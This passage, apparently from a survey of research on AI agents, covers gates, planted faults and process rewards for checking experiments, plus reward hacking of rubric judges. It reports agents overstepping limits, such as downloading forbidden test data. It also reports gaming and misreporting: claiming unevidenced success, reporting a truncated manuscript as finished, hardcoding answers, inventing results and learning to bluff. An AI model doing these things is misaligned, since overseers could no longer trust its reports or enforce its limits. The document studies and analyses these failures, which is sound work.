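A supervisor can use the same figures to estimate roughly how many real faults remain. If the agent found 70% of the planted faults and seven real ones, there were probably about ten real faults, so about three remain. This assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, which is often too optimistic, because people plant faults they have already thought of, and the most damaging errors may be ones nobody expected.

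An agent may also learn what planted faults look like. If every test contains exactly one fault, the agent can stop checking as soon as it finds one. If the faults are always in the data-loading code, or in the most recently modified file, it can look only there. Its detection rate would rise without its checking getting any better. To make this less likely, supervisors can reuse real bugs that programmers made and later fixed, vary the number and location of faults, and leave some kinds of fault out of training for use in a final test.

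The last two studies planted errors to test auditors, not the agents doing the research. A model that finds altered claims in someone else's report may still fail to check its own experiment for data leakage.

### Instructions, self-review and gates

Noticing a failed check is useful only if something happens as a result. Developers can tell an agent to run a check, ask it to review its own work, or build a gate, which is a check that stops the work when it fails, whatever the agent writes about it. The table compares several designs.

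| Design | What it guarantees | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Nothing | Whether to run the check and act on the result |
| Self-review | At most, that a review exists | Whether the review is critical and leads to changes |
| Dry run in Deep Researcher Agent | The code completes a couple of training steps | Every fault that doesn't cause a crash |
| EviBound | The run finished, the required files exist, and any specified metrics are in range | Whether the results are sound and the range is strict enough |
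| FARS | The agent follows an approved plan and produces complete output | Whether the plan includes the right checks and the results support the claim |
| Controls before results | The analysis script handles known cases correctly | Whether the data are sound and the controls cover the likely faults |

DiscoveryAgent downloaded test data during a project on proteins, although Queen and colleagues had told it not to. An auditing agent found the round in which the leak happened. The researchers restored the previous round's checkpoint, blocked the relevant web addresses and reran the later rounds. Blocking an address is more reliable than an instruction in a prompt because it works whether or not the agent follows the instruction.

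Self-review has a similar weakness. In 82.5% of the runs described in the previous section, the agent left a severe flaw in place. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) argues that a separate component has to give the verdict and that the controlling software has to enforce it. In the paper's small pilot on multi-step questions, an agent without such checks ran until it hit a limit in all ten attempts and never produced an answer. With them, it answered eight correctly and declined to answer the other two. The pilot also changed how the agent's loop handled repeated actions, so the checks may not account for all of the improvement.

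A gate can apply a fixed rule or use a judge. Fixed rules take little compute and produce the same result every time, but Afoud and Wu note that a rule will miss any error it doesn't cover. In *Deep Researcher Agent* (Zhang, 2026), for example, the agent must do a dry run of the code, typically for two training steps, before starting a long training job. This stopped 18% of planned experiments, mostly because of mismatched dimensions, missing imports or inconsistent settings, and fewer than 3% of the remaining jobs crashed later.

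A two-step dry run saves a lot of computing time, but code with a silent failure completes both steps as easily as correct code. The dry run already calculates a loss, so comparing the first value with the expected one would take almost no extra time and would catch some of these failures.

### Two systems with stricter gates

In *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, Chen (2025) compared prompts with gates on eight small tasks, such as loading a dataset or training an image model. An agent told to reflect on and criticise its own work claimed success on all eight, but none of the claims had the required evidence. With a gate that checked for this evidence after each run, two of the eight tasks failed. EviBound also has a second gate, which checks before the run that the task's success criteria are complete. With both gates, seven tasks passed and the system blocked the other before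 it started.

The contrast between eight claims and no evidence partly reflects record-keeping. The gate checks for a run in MLflow, a program that logs experiments, but the prompted agent didn't have to use MLflow and could have done some of the work without leaving a record there. Chen also counts the two tasks that failed with a single gate as false claims, although the gate as described would have kept both out of the final report.

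EviBound's rules check that evidence exists but not that it is sound. One of Chen's example contracts accepts any validation loss from 0 to 5. That range would admit a ten-category classifier whose loss is stuck near 1.46 because of a double softmax, or one that has learned nothing and has a loss of 2.30. The building-energy study from the previous section would also pass, because its broken neural network ran to the end and produced all its files. When a metric falls outside the range, EviBound sends the task back for changes to the contract. The task could then pass because the range was widened, without any fix to the work.

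FARS relies on planning as well as fixed rules. Tang and colleagues separate the software that runs the project from the agent that does the experiments, because an agent that controls both its work and its reports can lower its own success criteria unnoticed. The plan puts baselines before the main experiments. The software gives the agent one item at a time, and a separate review agent must approve the agent's intended approach to each one. Afterwards the agent assesses its own work, while fixed rules check that the output is complete. After the main experiments, another gate determines whether the results justify further analysis or the project should end as a negative result.

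Many faults still got past the gates. Volunteer reviewers examined 140 of the papers, with access to the code, logs and raw data, and at least one reviewer reported an integrity problem in 39 of them (28%). The categories of problem included invented results and badly designed experiments. Tang and colleagues didn't run FARS without its gates, so we can't tell how many problems the gates prevented.

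### Controls that run before the results

*Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies how much skill a small model loses when a video game doesn't wait for its decisions. AI agents wrote the code and ran the experiments, and the researchers reviewed every design and result. Before each experiment, they fixed the plan and the pass marks, and stored a digital fingerprint of the plan's text so that any later change would be detectable. Every analysis script also had to give the right answers on positive and negative controls before it processed real results.

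These controls test the script but not the data that goes into it. For one experiment, the team recorded 150 games and built a program to replay them. They had decided beforehand not to trust the replay unless at least 90% of the games had exactly the same numbers of shots, hits and kills as the recordings. None of the 150 matched, so they didn't use the results. The replayed players hit about 99% of their shots, compared with 81–88% in the recordings, and 124 games had more kills than shots. The program's self-test couldn't reveal the fault because it compared the program with another that followed the same wrong rule for held buttons.

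They then built a better version, which narrowly failed two more checks before passing a third. They had changed the pass mark between attempts, which could have made the pass meaningless. But they reported every attempt, used new games each time, and showed that the final version also met the previous pass mark. They also disclosed that the new data never tested their last correction, which was for long waits at the end of a game, because none of the new games had one. A gate can record that a check passed, but it took a person to notice that the check didn't cover this correction.

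Fixed rules were enough to catch a simpler problem in the same project. When an agent that was supposed to typeset the manuscript cut it from 7,545 words to about 1,100 and reported that it had finished, a word count exposed the missing text.

A stricter gate would have helped with the broken baseline in the building-energy study. For example, the software could keep any comparison out of the abstract unless the baseline explained at least half of the variation in energy use. The neural network baseline in that study explained 7.6%. But even a good model might explain only 40% for a building with very erratic energy use, and the gate would then block a sound experiment. So the agent needs a way to appeal, and someone else has to decide the appeal. That person could ask for new evidence, such as a run of the same baseline code on a public dataset where its correct score is known.

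## Training agents by rewarding their checks

A gate can stop an agent from publishing a bad result, but it doesn't change the agent, which may make the same mistake in its next project. Developers could instead reward good checks during training, so that the agent learns to run and act on them without being told. One team has done this for software repair, and another has trained a research agent with a rubric that includes scientific integrity. Both report better agents, but there is much less evidence that either agent checks its work more carefully.

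### One round of training

In each round of reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task several times, and training pushes it towards what it did in the attempts with higher rewards and away from what it did in the others. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the size of this push for attempt i is called its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s,

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward, r̄ is the average reward over all attempts at the task, and s is their standard deviation. Every step in an attempt normally gets the same advantage, including steps that contributed nothing.

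Suppose a program averages the accuracies of its test batches without weighting them by size, so it can report the wrong overall accuracy when the last batch is smaller than the others. A model classifies ten examples in batches of four, four and two, and gets only the last two wrong. Its accuracy is 80%, but the program reports 67%. An agent has to fix the bug, and it succeeds if its fix passes hidden tests.

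In one attempt, the agent runs this ten-example case and gets 67%. It changes the formula, reruns the case and gets 80%, then runs the project's existing tests and submits. In another attempt, the agent reads the file, guesses the right change and submits it without running anything. Both changes pass the hidden tests, so both attempts get a reward of 1.

If two other attempts fail and get 0, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Both successes have an advantage of +1 and both failures −1, so training encourages submitting without a check as strongly as it encourages reproducing the bug first. If all four attempts had passed, every advantage would be zero and the agent would learn nothing from the task.

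### Orchard's score for checking

*Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent-training framework developed at Microsoft Research with two universities. For software repair, the framework adds a process reward to the outcome reward from hidden tests. A judge reads the whole attempt and the final code change, then gives seven scores between 0 and 1. The process reward is the weighted average of these scores.

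| Dimension | Weight | Full marks | No marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix quality | 0.15 | A small change that removes the root cause, in files the agent has read | A sprawling, unrelated or unusable change |
| Relevance of the agent's tests | 0.18 | They show the bug before the fix and check the same behaviour afterwards | They don't exercise the changed behaviour |
| Coverage | 0.12 | The main case, edge cases and failures | One easy case |
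| Rigour | 0.15 | Precise comparisons with expected values | A script that prints "passed" whatever happens |
| Discriminativeness | 0.14 | A wrong or partial fix would clearly fail | The tests would pass with any fix |
| Regression guard | 0.12 | The agent deliberately runs the relevant existing tests | It doesn't try to find out whether it broke anything |
| Verification integrity | 0.14 | The tests really ran, and the agent acted on failures before submitting | The agent ignored a real failure, or submitted without any check |

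The last six dimensions concern the agent's own checks and make up 0.85 of the weight. Three of them, with a combined weight of 0.46, closely match the conditions for careful checking given earlier. Relevance measures whether the agent chose a check that suits the particular bug, discriminativeness measures whether the check would fail if the fix were wrong, and verification integrity measures whether the result affected what the agent did.

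A test's relevance is hard to assess without knowing the right answer, so the judge also receives a hidden reference containing the official tests and the official fix. Suppose the agent in the accuracy example tests its change on twelve examples in three batches of four. This test would pass on the broken program too, because batches of equal size need no weighting. The judge is more likely to notice this if the official test in its reference has a smaller last batch. Peng and colleagues let the judge use the reference only for relevance, coverage and discriminativeness. They tell it not to require the same edit as the official fix, and not to mark the agent down for failing to run tests the agent couldn't see.

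They also tell the judge to penalise an agent for ignoring or misreporting a failure, but not for encountering one. Error messages are a normal part of exploring a program, and an agent has to make something fail to reproduce a bug properly. If the judge deducted points for every failure, the agent in the first attempt would lose some for seeing 67%, while the agent that ran nothing would lose none.

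The next table applies the rubric to the four attempts. The scores are invented, as is the rule for combining the two rewards, which adds half the process score to the hidden test result.

| Attempt | Hidden tests | Process score | Advantage, tests only | Advantage, tests and process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the bug and fixes it | Pass | 0.94 | +1 | +1.28 |
| Guesses the fix and runs nothing | Pass | 0.15 | +1 | +0.59 |
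| Tests carefully but misses an edge case | Fail | 0.80 | −1 | −0.59 |
| Breaks the program and runs nothing | Fail | 0 | −1 | −1.29 |

Training now reinforces the verified fix about twice as strongly as the lucky one. It also discourages the careful failure less than the careless one, so the agent can learn something useful from a task it never solves. But the balance between the two rewards matters, because with the process score alone, the careful failure would score 0.80 and the lucky fix only 0.15. Training could then produce an agent that is good at testing but bad at fixing bugs.

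The rubric has no way to reward an agent for correctly deciding that a check isn't worth running. For example, an agent that fixes a spelling mistake in a comment and submits it gets at most 0.15. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which also uses a rubric-based process reward for software repair, deals with wasted checks earlier, when the model learns by imitating successful repairs. It removes repeated test runs from these examples if the agent hadn't changed the code in between. This makes sense for a test that always gives the same result. In a machine learning experiment, however, rerunning unchanged code with a new seed can be the right check, and an agent trained this way might learn to skip it.

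### A gain of 0.6 points

Peng and colleagues tested their agents on the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. They trained several versions of the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and averaged three test runs for each.

| Training | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 61.4% |
| Feedback from a larger model on each word | 66.1% |
| Outcome reward | 69.1% |
| Outcome reward and feedback from the larger model | 69.3% |
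| Rubric-based process reward | 69.7% |

Training with the process reward raised the score 8.3 points above the original model's, to 69.7%, but training with the outcome reward alone raised it 7.7 points, to 69.1%. The fair comparison is between these two scores, which differ by three bugs in 500. The outcome-only model is also a strong baseline, because its training kept an informative group of eight from every 16 attempts at a task, including three to five successes where possible.

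A difference of 0.6 points could easily be due to chance. If all 1,500 answers from each model were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.7 points. Both models faced the same 500 bugs, which reduces the standard error, but probably not below about 0.6 points, because the process-reward model's success on a given bug must vary a lot between attempts. It would have fixed 82.4% of the bugs if someone had always picked the best of six attempts. The three test runs also don't show how much the result would change if the researchers retrained the model.

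The researchers reached the paper's highest figure, 73.0%, by generating six attempts per bug and using a second model to choose one. They had trained that model on attempts from earlier experiments. The figure therefore isn't evidence that the process reward helps.

SWE-bench Verified also has the flaws that OpenAI found: leading models had seen some of the tasks in training, and some of the tests reject correct fixes. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites another study that found SWE-bench tests accepting incorrect fixes. These flaws affect absolute scores more than comparisons between two versions of one model. But they could hide a real benefit of the process reward, because a more robust fix doesn't raise an agent's score if the tests would have accepted the weaker one.

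Peng and colleagues conclude that training improved both the agent's repairs and its checking. Their evidence for better checking is that the judge's average score rose steadily to 0.76. This is weak evidence because training was designed to raise that score. The judge is also given the official fix, so its scores may have risen partly because the agent solved more bugs. Their graph of individual dimensions shows five of the seven, omitting rigour and discriminativeness, the two most relevant to whether a check could have failed.

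The researchers could measure the quality of the agent's tests more directly, without a judge, by running them on the original program, several deliberately wrong fixes, and the official fix. Good tests would pass only on the official fix. Doing the same for the model trained only on outcomes would show how much the process reward had improved the tests.

### Training an agent to replicate research

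Most research doesn't come with hidden tests, as software repair does, so *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) uses published figures instead. The researchers all work at Inherent, which trained the agent they evaluate. The agent, Faraday, is a version of Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model, and uses GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex program to write code.

For each task, Faraday receives a paper with one results figure removed and has to produce that figure by running the experiment. It has 60 minutes, one-seventh of a graphics processor and internet access. Many of the original experiments took far longer, so the researchers instruct it to run the most faithful smaller version. A program removes the figures, and the researchers then inspect every task by hand. They made 310 tasks from 100 papers. The 242 training tasks come from machine learning papers,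 and the 68 test tasks come from papers that apply AI to other sciences.

Comparing Faraday's figure with the original isn't enough to judge the work, because an agent could draw a convincing curve without doing the experiment, and an honest smaller experiment may give different numbers. A language model therefore writes a rubric for each task, without seeing the original figure. The rubric has five dimensions:

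- how closely the new figure matches the original
- how well the result supports the paper's claim
- whether the experiment implements and tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing time
- whether it acted with scientific integrity, which includes following its instructions and not cheating

The researchers don't show the agent the rubric, which makes it harder for the agent to write for the criteria instead of doing good work. The judge, another copy of GPT-5.5 in Codex, gets the rubric, the original figure, the agent's files and the full trajectory. It has ten minutes to investigate and can rerun the agent's code. Orchard's judge has much less access and reads a shortened record of the attempt. Three judges score each training attempt, and the researchers average the scores to reduce noise. The judges also estimate how much each turn contributed, so a decisive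 experiment can get more credit than a wasted step.

The overall score is an average of the five dimensions, so an attempt can fail on integrity and still score well. If the dimensions count equally, an agent with 0 for integrity and full marks for everything else would get 0.8. Training compares attempts at the same task, and an honest attempt with 1 for integrity and an average of 0.7 on the other dimensions would get 0.76, so training would favour the dishonest one. A judge that detects cheating would probably lower some of the other scores too, particularly the one for whether the experiment tests what the paper describes.

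### Faraday's results

According to the judge, Faraday did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine learning tasks and 60% of the test tasks. The 60% is more useful because the machine learning tasks are the same kind as the training tasks and may even be the same ones. On the test tasks, Faraday's average score was 6% higher than Claude Opus 4.8's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's.

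Three equally good agents would each win about a third of the tasks. If the 60% means that Faraday beat both rivals at once, it is well above a third, even with a standard error of about 6 points for 68 tasks. Some tasks share a paper, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

Two comparisons make the result more convincing. Falck and colleagues tested the original Qwen3.6-27B with the same software and the same access to Codex. Faraday did better across almost the whole range of scores, so simply combining a small model with a coding tool doesn't explain its advantage. They also tried to improve GPT-5.5's prompt, which reduced the gap only slightly. But these comparisons evaluate the whole training method, so they don't show how much the integrity score contributed, or whether the agent would have learned as much from the other four dimensions.

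Human rankings provide some evidence from outside the training process. The company paid 20 people who had a PhD or were working towards one to rank sets of three or six attempts. They could see the original figure, the code and the transcript, and produced 117 rankings. The company chose attempts where the judge had found Faraday better, and the experts also preferred Faraday's work to that of both rivals. This suggests that the judge's preference wasn't merely a quirk. But because of how the attempts were chosen, the rankings are poor evidence of how often Faraday wins overall, and they can't reveal cases where the judge wrongly preferred a rival.

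Falck and colleagues also read individual attempts and concluded that Faraday behaves more like a human scientist than the other models do. They found that it implements the mechanism behind a paper's claim instead of hardcoding the expected output. When it scales down an experiment, it still tests the paper's original question. They also found that it avoids shortcuts that would make its results look better.

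These improvements matter if they hold up, because other agents have often failed in the same ways. The agent that used a constant of 8.0 regardless of its own estimate had written the expected answer into its code, and the PEGASUS replication left out the special pretraining that the paper was about. But none of the three improvements is the same as choosing a check that could fail. An agent could implement the right mechanism and still never look for leakage or try a second seed. A company also has an interest in judging its own model's work favourably, so other researchers should repeat the comparison without knowing which agent produced each attempt.

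### Criteria from strong and weak attempts

Orchard's researchers wrote their rubric by hand, while Faraday's comes from a language model that reads the paper. *ADAPRA* (Naik, Chari and colleagues, 2026) derives its criteria from agents' earlier attempts. It uses 38 data science competitions from the website Kaggle, where an agent builds a model and submits predictions, and the site ranks them by comparing them with hidden answers. An agent had already made five attempts at each.

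The researchers gave a language model the record and files of each attempt and told it whether the attempt was in the top or bottom quarter for that competition. The model listed 906 behaviours that might explain the results, of which 564 were problems and 342 were good practices. The researchers kept 519 of these, the good practices from strong attempts and the problems from weak ones, and grouped them into 17 criteria. They then added two criteria about making progress between attempts. One criterion is to compare the first working model with at least one stronger type of model.

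Comparing attempts at the same competition prevents habits from looking useful just because the task was easy. But the method finds only associations, so strong attempts might include a habit that didn't improve the score, and the language model's account of which behaviours mattered can only be a guess.

ADAPRA has a second agent review the work against the criteria, without training the first agent. The review happens at regular intervals and once more when the first agent tries to finish. In one competition, the agent had to recognise spoken commands, but a wrong file path made every test recording load as silence. It labelled all 158,538 clips "unknown", and its log contained no error that would have revealed the problem. The reviewer checked the predictions, found identical probabilities for every clip, traced the problem to the path and told the agent how to fix it.

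The reviewer can also add criteria as it learns about a task. For example, in a competition to predict house prices, it added a check for whether the predictions varied much less than the real prices.

With the original software, the best of five attempts by an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model beat an average of 44.5% of the leaderboard on these 38 competitions. Letting the agent keep its files between attempts raised this to 60.8%, and adding the reviews raised it to 69.0%, so the reviews account for about a third of the gain. The best attempt was chosen using the Kaggle scores, which the agent couldn't do, so the average attempt is a fairer measure. By that measure, the reviews raised the result from 51.3% to 61.0%.

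The criteria came from the same 38 competitions, but they also worked in 54 harder ones, where the whole system scored 14.8 points higher than the original software. The reviewer is a different and probably more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so some of the benefit may come from its general advice. Naik and colleagues found that the system did worse when the reviewer couldn't run code or couldn't add new criteria.

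An earlier version of the reviewer reported every criterion, most of which the agent had met, and the agent's next step was much the same whether or not the report contained a failure. During development, the agent also sometimes failed to open a file containing the review, although it had been instructed to. The final version therefore puts only relevant failures, with suggested fixes, directly into the agent's conversation. A developer could also reward an agent during training for meeting such criteria, but the experiment doesn't show whether the agent would keep checking once the reviewer was gone.

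### Whether checks need their own reward

An agent might learn to check its work from outcome rewards alone, if checking helps it succeed. CodeMidas provides evidence on this. Ye and colleagues trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 model on 5,545 programming tasks. In each, the agent had to restore a feature the researchers had removed from a public software project. It got a reward of 1 if its code passed hidden tests and 0 otherwise, with no reward for checking.

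The agent still ran more checks as training went on. The average number of different checking commands it ran after its last code change rose from 2.03 to 2.53. On three outside benchmarks, the average rose from 0.80 to 0.96, from 0.93 to 0.99 and from 2.01 to 2.61. Among attempts at the same task at the same stage of training, those in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 6.6).

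These figures count commands whether or not they are useful checks, so a script that always prints "passed" would count as much as one that could expose a bug. The checks also may not be the cause of the higher pass rate, because an agent with a nearly finished solution has something to test and perhaps time left to test it, while a stuck agent may never get that far.

Even if the checks caused the whole difference, the outcome reward would encourage them only weakly. With a pass rate near 45%, the standard deviation of the reward is about 0.5, so a difference of 4.2 points in the pass rate gives attempts with checks an average advantage only about 0.08 higher than attempts without them. In the invented example, adding the process score gave the verified fix an advantage 0.69 higher than the lucky fix. Training can still learn from a weak signal over thousands of attempts, as the rise from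 2.03 to 2.53 suggests, but rewarding checks directly should work much faster. The main danger of a direct reward is that it will also encourage anything the judge mistakes for a good check.

Outcome rewards also depend on good hidden tests. Ye and colleagues removed tasks where an agent could recover the deleted code, or where the tests accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one. Training on 3,000 filtered tasks worked better than training on about 8,000 unfiltered ones. The filtering also removed tasks that were too easy or too hard to learn from, so better tests are only part of the explanation.

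In research, an outcome reward can discourage checking. The earlier classifier scores 73% with duplicates in its test data and 70% without them. If the reward is the accuracy that the agent reports, an agent that finds and removes the duplicates loses three points, so training would favour agents that never look for them. If the developer instead scores the classifier on clean photographs that the agent has never seen, finding the duplicates does not lower the reward and may help the agent choose a better model.

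The case for rewarding checks separately is therefore stronger in research than in software repair. When reliable hidden tests exist, an outcome reward already encourages some checking, and Orchard's process reward added at most a small gain in bugs fixed. An outcome reward may not improve checking, or may make it worse, when the agent measures its own success or when the result is a claim that no hidden test can settle.

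### From software repair to research

Of these systems, only Faraday was trained to do research, and its tasks are replications of published results. Orchard's and SWE-TRACE's findings on checking concern only software repair, while CodeMidas covers a wider range of programming tasks. ADAPRA's competitions are closer to machine learning research because agents have to deal with leakage and unsound validation. But a competition has a fixed goal and a leaderboard. ADAPRA also improves an agent's work through feedback, without changing the model.

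Good habits from software repair might carry over to research. Reproducing a bug before fixing it is similar to running a positive control, since both show that a check can detect the fault. But many software checks finish in seconds, while rerunning an experiment with another seed can take hours. Faraday had an hour for each task, and one of its five scores was for using computing time well. A second seed would have used time that could have gone into a larger experiment, so this kind of training may do little to teach an agent when repeated runs are worth the time.

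It is also harder to judge whether a research check was relevant, because a new experiment has no official answer comparable to the official fix that Orchard's judge can look at. Planted faults could provide one in training as well as in testing. A developer who has put duplicates into a dataset could reward the agent for reporting the correct score with the duplicates removed, which is harder to fake than a description of a search for them.

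## Whether rewarded checking stays informative

The argument that rewarding checks leads to box-ticking has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training rewards only what the judge can see.
2. It is easier to see that an agent ran a check than to see whether the check could have failed.
3. Training favours the easiest behaviour that earns the reward.
4. So the agent's checks turn into rituals.

Rewarding checks would be self-defeating if the premises always held, but recent experiments suggest that they hold only under certain conditions, some of which developers can control.

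### A model of measured and unmeasured work

Economists worked out a version of this argument for human employees. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure.

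Suppose a research assistant divides her day between running standard checks, which her supervisor can count, and working out what could be wrong with the experiment, which the supervisor can't observe. If she spends c hours on checks and h hours on thinking, her work is worth

value = 10√(c × h),

so it is worth nothing unless she does both. She is happy to work 10 hours and doesn't mind how she divides them. Working T hours, where T is more than 10, has a personal cost to her of (T − 10)²/2.

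On a flat wage, she agrees to spend five hours on each task, and her work is worth 50. If the supervisor offers a bonus of 2 for every hour of checks, each hour of thinking about the experiment costs her 2 in lost bonus, so she stops thinking about it. She spends 12 hours on checks, stopping when the bonus no longer makes up for the effort of working longer. Her work is then worth nothing, even though she works more hours than before. Even a tiny bonus would end the thinking, so the flat wage is best, as Holmstrom and Milgrom prove for jobs of this kind.

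The example assumes that checks are worthless without thought, which is too harsh, since running the same 18 checks on every program still finds bugs. It also assumes that the two tasks compete for time. Holmstrom and Milgrom give a more general formula, and for an employee who is indifferent to risk, it amounts to

best bonus = B_c + B_h × (dh/dc),

where B_c and B_h are the values of another hour of checks and another hour of thinking, and dh/dc is the change in thinking time that an extra hour of checks causes. Let B_c be 1 and B_h be 2. If every extra hour of checks takes half an hour away from thinking, the best bonus is 1 − 1 = 0. If the checks turn up surprises that prompt half an hour of extra thinking, the best bonus is 1 + 1 = 2, which is more than the checks are worth by themselves. Much of the disagreement about box-ticking is therefore about whether running checks makes an agent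 think less or more about what could be wrong.

The model fits AI training only loosely. Training changes the agent itself, whereas a bonus doesn't change what an employee likes doing. Training also doesn't usually penalize an agent for effort, so the two tasks compete only when time or computing power is limited, as in Faraday's one-hour experiments.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest changing the jobs instead of the pay, by giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A developer could similarly have software run the standard checks on every experiment, so the agent would have no reason to run them for show.

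### What a judge can see

A judge sometimes gives credit for things that aren't in the response. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a response to a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after a heart operation. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lives. The response only mentioned that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marked the criterion as met.

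To measure how often model judges give credit for generic statements, researchers took 1,000 responses that had earned credit in training and had another model delete everything that met one criterion, leaving the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for that criterion in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When the generic statements were deleted instead and the required content was left in, they gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. Deleting the required content therefore lowered the rate of credit by only 11 and 25 percentage points compared with deleting the generic statements. A research agent graded by such a judge could probably earn credit for a leakage test by writing a sensible paragraph about leakage instead of running the test.

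Both judges could only read text, not test anything. Judges that can act are harder to fool. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops the Qwen models, compared judges for training a model to build web pages. When the judge looked at code and screenshots, the model learned to write longer and longer code to raise its score. When the judge clicked through the finished page instead, the code stayed about the same length and the model did better on test tasks.

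Developers can also train the judge. *VeriCUA* (2026) trained a judge for agents that operate computers by comparing its verdicts with the true outcomes. The judge learned what to check and when to stop. It scored 5.36 points higher than GPT-5.4 given a few examples in its prompt, and used about half as many tokens for its checks.

The same approach could show whether a research agent's check is informative. If an agent searches for near-duplicates and finds none, the judge can add 20 duplicates to the data and rerun the search. If the search still finds none, the check would have passed whether or not the original data contained duplicates. This test takes more compute than reading a report, so the second premise is mostly about judges that use little compute.

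### Rubric scores that rise while answers get worse

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a model trains against an imperfect judge for a long time. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. One version used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger and costs more to run. Every 25 training steps, three leading models also graded the answers with the same rubrics.

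The researchers looked at criteria that the training judge had just started to credit, and calculated the share that all three of the other models rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three reject / weight of all newly credited criteria.

| Training judge | Questions | Agreement with the three models before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
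| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 92.1% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

A judge that is right 92% of the time can still be wrong about a fifth of the new credits, because training pushes the model toward answers the judge accepts, including some it accepts by mistake. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge lost a quarter of its improvement between steps 200 and 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving.

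About a third of the wrong credits went to answers that met only one part of a criterion with several parts. This could easily happen with research checks. For example, if a criterion requires the agent to shuffle the labels and then choose the features again, a grader might give credit to an agent that only shuffles the labels.

The strong judge didn't solve the whole problem. When the three leading models used the rubric to judge answers to medical questions, they preferred the trained model's answer in 85.8% of cases. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answer in 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. Judges without the rubric also preferred the original model in the science run, though by a smaller margin.

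The wording of the criteria probably contributed. In a sample of 500 rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that require something to be present, such as a topic, a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was on criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content. A model can meet "mentions side effects" by adding a sentence, true or not, and it rarely loses marks for adding too much. A judge has to check every claim to apply "contains no false claims". During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

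A rubric for research can have the same imbalance. An agent can meet a presence criterion such as "The report includes a label-shuffling test" by running the test at the wrong stage. The criterion "No information from the test set reached the model" is much closer to what the supervisor wants to know, but it is also much harder to judge.

These results all concern written answers, not experiments. The model never ran a check whose output could contradict it, so imitation was easier than it would be for a research agent. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each set-up only once, and their explanation about presence criteria relies on correlations. The judges without a rubric may have penalized long answers, though that would less easily explain the fall in factual correctness.

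### When training favours a bluff

The third premise is that training favours the easiest behaviour, but training can favour a difficult check if the reward is large enough and the check succeeds often enough.

In one experiment in *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), a model reads a short program and decides whether it is correct. Half of the programs contain a planted bug. If the model answers "buggy", it earns a reward r only if it gives an input on which the program fails. If it answers "correct", it gives no evidence and always earns a reward b, even if the program has a bug. This rule is meant to imitate bugs that a developer's tests miss.

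Calling a buggy program correct is a bluff that always pays. Looking for a failing input pays only with probability p, the model's success rate. The search therefore earns more on average if

p × r > b.

One of the models succeeded in 73.5% of its searches. If a successful search and a bluff both earn a reward of 1, searching earns 0.735 on average and bluffing earns 1, so training should teach the model to bluff. Training should favor searching if the reward for a successful search (r) is more than about 1.36 times the reward for bluffing (b). The researchers tested this rule in seven settings, which also included logic puzzles and school mathematics. Whenever searching had the higher average reward at the start of training, the model was still mostly honest at the end. When searching had the lower average reward, training usually led to bluffing, except in some runs just below the threshold.

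Those exceptions depended on a real check. In a control experiment, the researchers rewarded the honest answer at random, keeping the average reward the same at the start. Every run below the threshold then ended in bluffing. With a real check, some models became good enough at proving their answers that honesty brought more reward than bluffing before bluffing took over. Practice can therefore make models better at real checks, but only if the reward depends on whether the checks work.

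The bluffing model also hadn't necessarily lost the ability to find the right answer. Before training, the researchers had fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity. For some of the logic puzzles, this classifier could still identify the right answer after the model had stopped giving it. An agent that has learned to check its work superficially may likewise still be able to check it properly.

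### Why real checks might survive

Checks that catch bugs also raise the reward for the final result, so a developer who rewards both the checks and the result is partly rewarding the same thing twice. In CodeMidas, agents ran more checks as training went on, even though only the hidden tests earned a reward. In the economic model's terms, checks and good work are complements in such tasks. This argument is weaker in research, where finding a leak often lowers the score.

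People also learn care through drills. Pilots practise engine failures in a simulator until they respond correctly and automatically, and nobody concludes that their response to a real failure is only for show. Unlike a checklist, a drill makes something go wrong, and the instructor watches how the trainee responds. Rewarding an AI model for handling planted faults resembles a drill, while rewarding it for reporting checks is more like tracking how often Ontario hospitals used the surgical checklist. The comparison is only suggestive, because a model may generalise from its training very differently from a person.

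Even if an agent at first runs checks only to earn reward, the habit might carry over to work that nobody grades. Related experiments provide evidence both for and against this.

### Whether gaming or honesty spreads

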